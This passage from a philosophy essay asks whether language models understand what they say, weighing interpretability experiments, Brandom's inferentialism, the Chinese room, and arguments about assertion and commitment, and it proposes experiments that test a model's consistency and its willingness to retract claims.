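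Changing a network's internal state and observing the effect gives better evidence. Researchers altered Othello-GPT's record of a single square while leaving the list of moves unchanged. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board. This is hard to explain unless the network uses the record to predict moves.

Such experiments also need careful interpretation. Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge pattern until the model mentions the bridge in every answer shows that the pattern can affect what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence of what the pattern does at its usual strength. Hase's results similarly show that researchers can change an answer without finding where the model normally gets it.

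The evidence about the addition network is stronger because several kinds of change had the effects that the explanation predicts. Removing the waves ruined the answers, removing everything else improved them, and replacing most of the units with formulas made almost no difference. No experiment on a large language model described here tested an explanation nearly as thoroughly. There is good evidence that language models have common mechanisms for some facts, but the evidence about what those mechanisms are is still patchy.

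### Computation without understanding

Someone could accept all these findings and still say that they show only tracking and computation. The subtracting box also has a common mechanism, but it doesn't understand cold. The addition network's mechanism is more elaborate, and the network acquired it by training, but it is hard to see why either difference should turn computation into understanding.

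Freeborn's definition doesn't separate the two cases. The box compares temperatures instead of looking them up, its thermometer links it to the air, and it gives the right result for any pair of readings. So by this definition it seems to understand, to some small degree, whether the temperature has fallen by three degrees. Freeborn could accept this, since he calls his notion deliberately "thin" and says he isn't analysing the ordinary concept of understanding. But then an opponent can agree that networks understand in his sense and still deny that they understand in the sense that matters for the lookout.

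Beckmann and Queloz would say that networks have structures which serve some of the same functions as human understanding, and that we shouldn't expect them to resemble it in every way. Knowing that a network has found the principle behind its examples is useful, whatever we call this. But a telephone exchange also makes connections, so they need to say which connections amount to understanding. They answer that these are the ones the network uses to handle new cases. The subtracting box can also handle new cases, although an engineer had to give it the principle.

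A defender can also reply that we would find only tracking and computation in the lookout's nerve cells too. If she nevertheless understands something, we can't conclude that a system lacks understanding just because we can describe its workings in these terms.

This is a good reply to the view that understanding must be something over and above such workings, but it doesn't show that every such working is enough. We credit the lookout with understanding "vek" because she puts the call to many uses, and Evans's contrast between a rat's aversion and a person's belief applies to networks too. The addition network's circles only produce 113 scores. The network can't use the answer 7 to check somebody's change or decide how many eggs to buy. Othello-GPT's record of the board affects only its predictions of the next move. By contrast, editing the language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin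 changed both its answer about where the tower is and what it wrote about a walk through the city.

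## Do language models meet the inferentialist standard?

A language model trained only on text seems to have the inferences that the lookout had to acquire, but not the tracking that the lookout began with. If a user types "It is getting colder", the model can answer that the milk will keep, that the beans may need covering and that the air can't be getting warmer. But it can't sense temperature, so it can't tell whether the air is getting colder.

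This makes the model a hard case for Brandom, who said that thermostats and parrots understand nothing because they can't reason with their responses. The model seems able to do that, though it lacks their reliable responses to their surroundings. An inferentialist who thinks the model also understands nothing will need a different reason.

The closest human case is the old man who has lost the feeling in his skin but still knows what follows from "vek". He can still see the ice on the trough, but the model has to use every word the way he uses "vek", without sensing when it applies. Brandom denies that a whole language could work this way.

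### Strong inferentialism and hyper-inferentialism

How much this matters depends on which links count as inferences. *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist* (Simonelli, 2023) starts from three views that Brandom distinguished in 1994. Weak inferentialism holds that a concept must have a role in inference, though other things may contribute to its content. Strong inferentialism holds that this role is the concept's whole content, if we count inferences broadly. Most readers take the broad sense to include the steps from seeing a red ball to saying "The ball is red" and from a claim to an action, such as fetching a blanket. Hyper-inferentialism counts only links between claims.

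Brandom calls himself a strong inferentialist, and most commentators think that hyper-inferentialism can't account for words like "red". Simonelli replies that strong inferentialism fails because it is circular. An inferentialist promises to explain what "red" means by giving the rules for using it. In the strong version, one rule is that someone who sees a red thing may say "That is red". But nobody can apply this rule without already knowing what it is for a thing to be red, which is what the rules were supposed to explain.

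A strong inferentialist might try to avoid the circle by describing red things in physical terms, as things that reflect certain kinds of light. Simonelli could answer that facts about light help explain how people came to have their rules for "red", but not what the word means. A philosopher could also say, as McDowell does, that experience contributes to the meaning of "red" in its own right. That may be correct, but it gives up the attempt to explain meaning by inference alone.

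Simonelli therefore drops the rule about seeing red things and replaces it with inferences about people who see them. Suppose we accept these claims:

- The ball is red.
- The ball is in front of Nora.
- The light is good.

We can infer that Nora is in a position to see that the ball is red. If we also accept that she can see colours, which we assume of most adults but not of someone colour-blind, we can infer that she sees that it is red, and therefore that she knows it. When we say she knows it, we treat her as entitled to the claim and accept it ourselves, as the pottery expert's colleagues did. Each step in this reasoning goes from some claims to another claim.

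Simonelli thinks Brandom held this view all along, and that Brandom's "broad" inferences are the ones people make about each other's reports. In *Articulating the Structure of Reasons*, Brandom (2025) describes the content of sentences as their role as premises and conclusions, which fits Simonelli's reading. But Brandom's example of people who see white things and shun them fits the usual reading better.

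### What a thermometer would add

If hyper-inferentialism is right, a text-only model needs no senses to grasp the full meaning of "cold". It can make the inferences about Nora, and it can infer that it can't feel the weather. If strong inferentialism is right, the model lacks some of the links that make up the meaning of "cold", so it can have at most a partial grasp of the word. It might grasp "and" more fully, since Brandom thinks that inferences between sentences fix the meaning of that word.

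Suppose an engineer connects the model to a thermometer and lets it switch on a greenhouse heater. The model now has links from the world to claims and from claims to action, so a strong inferentialist has less reason to deny that it grasps "cold". These links can't be enough by themselves, because a thermostat has them too. For a hyper-inferentialist, the thermometer may change what the model can know, but it doesn't change what the model's words mean.

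Simonelli uses the same distinction to answer McDowell's worry that thought with no outside constraint would be "spinning in the void". Nora is still entitled to say that the ball is red because she sees it. That is part of how she knows, but an account of what "red" means can leave it out. Similarly, a text-only model might understand "It is getting colder" but be entitled to report it only if someone typed in thermometer readings.

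Simonelli's argument is about what sentences mean, though, and it doesn't establish that a system that produces the right inferences grasps those sentences. Simonelli discusses language models in *Sapience without Sentience* (2026), which Sambrotta cites in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* (2026) for the idea that a system could have conceptual understanding, or sapience, without the conscious awareness that animals have.

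### Learning inferences from text

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory suits language models better than its rivals do. Their main evidence is how models learn to infer. Programmers wrote the rules of logic into older AI systems, but a language model is given no such rules and learns to go from "This is an apple" to "This is a fruit" by picking up how people use the words. Arai and Tsugawa regard this as material inference, with logic emerging later as a by-product, much as Brandom thinks people reason about rain before they have the word "if".

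Arai and Tsugawa also use language models to answer Fodor and Lepore's complaint that inferentialists can't separate facts from meanings. Most people may accept that brown cows are dangerous, but this is a fact about cows, not part of what "brown" and "cow" mean. They point out that a model's training text doesn't separate the two either. "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" are both just sentences in it, and the model learns from both in the same way. This fits Quine's view that there is no sharp line between facts and meanings. But it shows only that a model can learn to use words without drawing that line. Fodor and Lepore could reply that such a model has learned about cows and about meanings without telling them apart.

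Some of the other evidence is weak. Inferentialists explain words like "it" by their links to earlier words, and Arai and Tsugawa find such a link in BERT, an early language model. When BERT processes "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", one of its components connects "it" strongly with "that" and "pig". The example covers only one sentence and one component, and nobody altered the component to see whether the model relied on it.

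Arai and Tsugawa's most ambitious claim is that, for a conversational model, people's feedback establishes which answers are correct. After a model's first training, its developer usually asks people to compare pairs of its answers. A second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. Arai and Tsugawa reach their conclusion by comparing a low score to the sanctions that a community uses to enforce its norms in Brandom's account.

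This makes correctness too easy to change. If the people comparing answers preferred a confident mistake about frost to a hesitant truth, the mistake would become correct. Brandom tries to avoid this result by distinguishing what people treat as correct from what is correct. A low score may also be a poor example of a sanction, since it may affect the model only as a foul taste affects a bird that eats a monarch butterfly.

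Arai and Tsugawa think the difference between strong and hyper-inferentialism doesn't affect their argument, because text-only models may fit the hyper version and models that process images may fit the strong one. But they say that text-only models are spinning in McDowell's void. Simonelli denies that hyper-inferentialism has this consequence. Arai and Tsugawa mainly argue that inferentialism describes models' language well, and they leave open whether models use concepts in Brandom's full sense.

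### The Chinese room

Another tradition holds that skill with symbols, however great, can't amount to understanding. In 1980, the American philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to pass back correct answers without understanding a word of Chinese. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, Searle concluded that no computer understands a language merely by running a program, since the computer has nothing he lacks in the room.

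The man in Searle's Chinese room can state every rule he follows, because he can read his instructions aloud. The answers he passes out can even include a perfect Chinese explanation of what the word for "cold" means. So his problem isn't an inability to put things into words. If Searle is right, being able to state all its own rules wouldn't help a model understand either. The lookout has the opposite problem, because she uses her signal well but can't say what sets it off.

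Inferentialists needn't accept the Chinese room argument, since the man in the room may be the wrong place to look for understanding, just as no single neuron in a Chinese speaker understands Chinese. In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that models' sentences mean nothing because models lack the necessary intentions. They reject the inferentialist reply that a concept's role among other concepts could supply the meaning instead, but allow that people can still learn true things from these sentences.

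### Who answers for the claim?

A different complaint starts from Brandom's view that asserting something means taking on a commitment. If the lookout tells the village that frost is coming, people may ask her why she thinks so, hold her to what follows from it and blame her if she made it up. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, argues that debates about whether models' words refer to anything overlook this. A model may refer to Paris and still produce falsehoods about it, so we also need to ask about assertion and accountability.

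Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that when a person talks with a model, the person carries all the commitments. Only people judge whether an answer is correct and are responsible for what happens when someone acts on it, and an answer that nobody reads counts for nothing. If a model forecasts a mild night and the beans freeze, the farmer can blame the company that sold him the model, or himself. On this account the model hasn't made a mistake, because it never committed itself to anything.

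Fenoglio thinks better models won't change this, because undertaking a commitment means holding a position among people who can challenge and sanction one another, and "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". Models that accurately describe their own trained habits therefore don't count against the argument. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position.

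This account is more plausible for responsibility than for understanding. Suppose a village council declares that a parrot must answer for what it says, and withholds the parrot's seed whenever it calls a green thing red. The parrot now has something like a position, but understands no more than before. Fenoglio could reply that the parrot must also be able to challenge others and give reasons when they challenge it. But those are abilities, and behaviour is evidence of them. Brandom's seventeen-year-olds, who may understand a loan without being able to sign for one, also suggest that understanding doesn't depend on having the relevant position.

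*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, the article on which Sambrotta comments, relies on the difference between following a rule and conforming to it. According to Sambrotta, it argues that models learn which words tend to follow others, and that such regularities never amount to norms of inference. Children, by contrast, learn to speak among people who treat what they say as right or wrong and expect them to answer for it. A model may give reasons, meet challenges and retract claims, but on this view it is only simulating assertion.

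The article also considers two more generous descriptions of what models do:

- A model might assert things on someone's behalf, as a spokesman does. But in most conversations nobody in particular has taken responsibility for what it will say.
- It might make half-formed assertions, as a small child does. The article replies that a small child is already partly sensitive to norms of inference, and that models respond only to statistical ones.

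Sambrotta calls models' statements "degenerate speech acts", because they have the form of assertions while nobody takes on the commitments that assertions normally carry.

The claim about statistics is the weakest part of this case. Othello-GPT's record of the board shows that a model trained on sequences can learn more than what usually comes next. It is also unclear why reward and correction should produce norms in a child but only regularities in a model. Sambrotta answers that adults treat the child as having made a commitment. But users often treat models this way too, when they ask for reasons and demand retractions. A model can also keep track of a user's commitments, for example by pointing out that the stew he has chosen contains bacon and that he said he was a vegetarian. A critic who calls this a simulation should explain what the real thing would add.

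In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton takes a middle position, granting that models' sentences play real roles in inference and that models adjust to norms. For example, a user asks what Paris is known for, hears about the Louvre, and explains that he meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and describes that town's replica of the Eiffel Tower. Leighton calls this norm-sensitivity and distinguishes it from norm-responsibility, which would require the model to recognise its statements as its own and regard itself as bound by them.

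Leighton argues that models lack this, since their corrections don't last. If a user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, it will agree, but it may repeat the mistake in a new conversation. Leighton thinks storing earlier conversations doesn't solve the problem, because a system can retrieve a statement without treating it as something it must defend or withdraw.

This may show that models can't *keep* commitments, but it doesn't show that they fail to understand what they say. A man with severe amnesia may tell his wife that it is getting colder, fetch her a shawl, and remember none of it ten minutes later. He understood the remark when he made it. Leighton also says that better training won't close the gap because the gap is conceptual, but elsewhere describes it as something missing from the design of current systems. If the gap is only a missing feature,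 engineers might be able to add it.

### What an inferentialist could test

An inferentialist who cares about inferential mastery can measure a lot through experiments, but no experiment will satisfy someone who thinks that commitment depends entirely on a speaker's position.

Experimenters could measure whether a model keeps its claims consistent. Leighton notes that a model may reason its way to one answer to a moral dilemma, then to the opposite answer in a new conversation or after a change of wording. An experimenter could show the model both answers and see whether it withdraws one or finds a relevant difference between the cases. People should take the same test, since they contradict themselves too. The vision-language models that broke their own rules for calling an apple red would do badly on a simple version of this test.

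Another question is whether a model withdraws claims it can no longer support. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and treated its answer as a set of commitments. Muhammad then made the model use more morally loaded words and told it to assume a finding that conflicted with one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its position, but it didn't clearly take back what it had said. Because the study covers one short answer from one model, it is more useful as a design for an experiment than as evidence.

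A larger experiment would need bad objections as well as good ones, because a model that gives up a conclusion whenever someone objects is responding to the objection rather than to the reasons. Suppose a model has concluded from the novice's "vek" that the milk will keep. Like the lookout, it should give this up if it learns that the novice was joking, but not if the user only asks, "Are you sure?"

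Testing whether a model can use a concept in new inferences is harder, because its training text contains many inferences about cold. Simonelli's example suggests a less familiar task. The experimenter could describe a red ball in front of Nora in good light, let the model conclude that she sees that it is red, and then mention that she is colour-blind. The model should stop saying that she sees that the ball is red, but still say that it is red.

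The experimenter could also use an invented concept, such as Brandom's "gleeb", and give the model a few inferences in place of the perfect tester. Suppose the model learns that gleeb things float, that nothing made of iron is gleeb, and that a gleeb thing stops being gleeb when it gets wet. If someone drops a gleeb cork into a pond, the model should notice that it can no longer infer from the first rule that the cork will float, and that the cork may float anyway.
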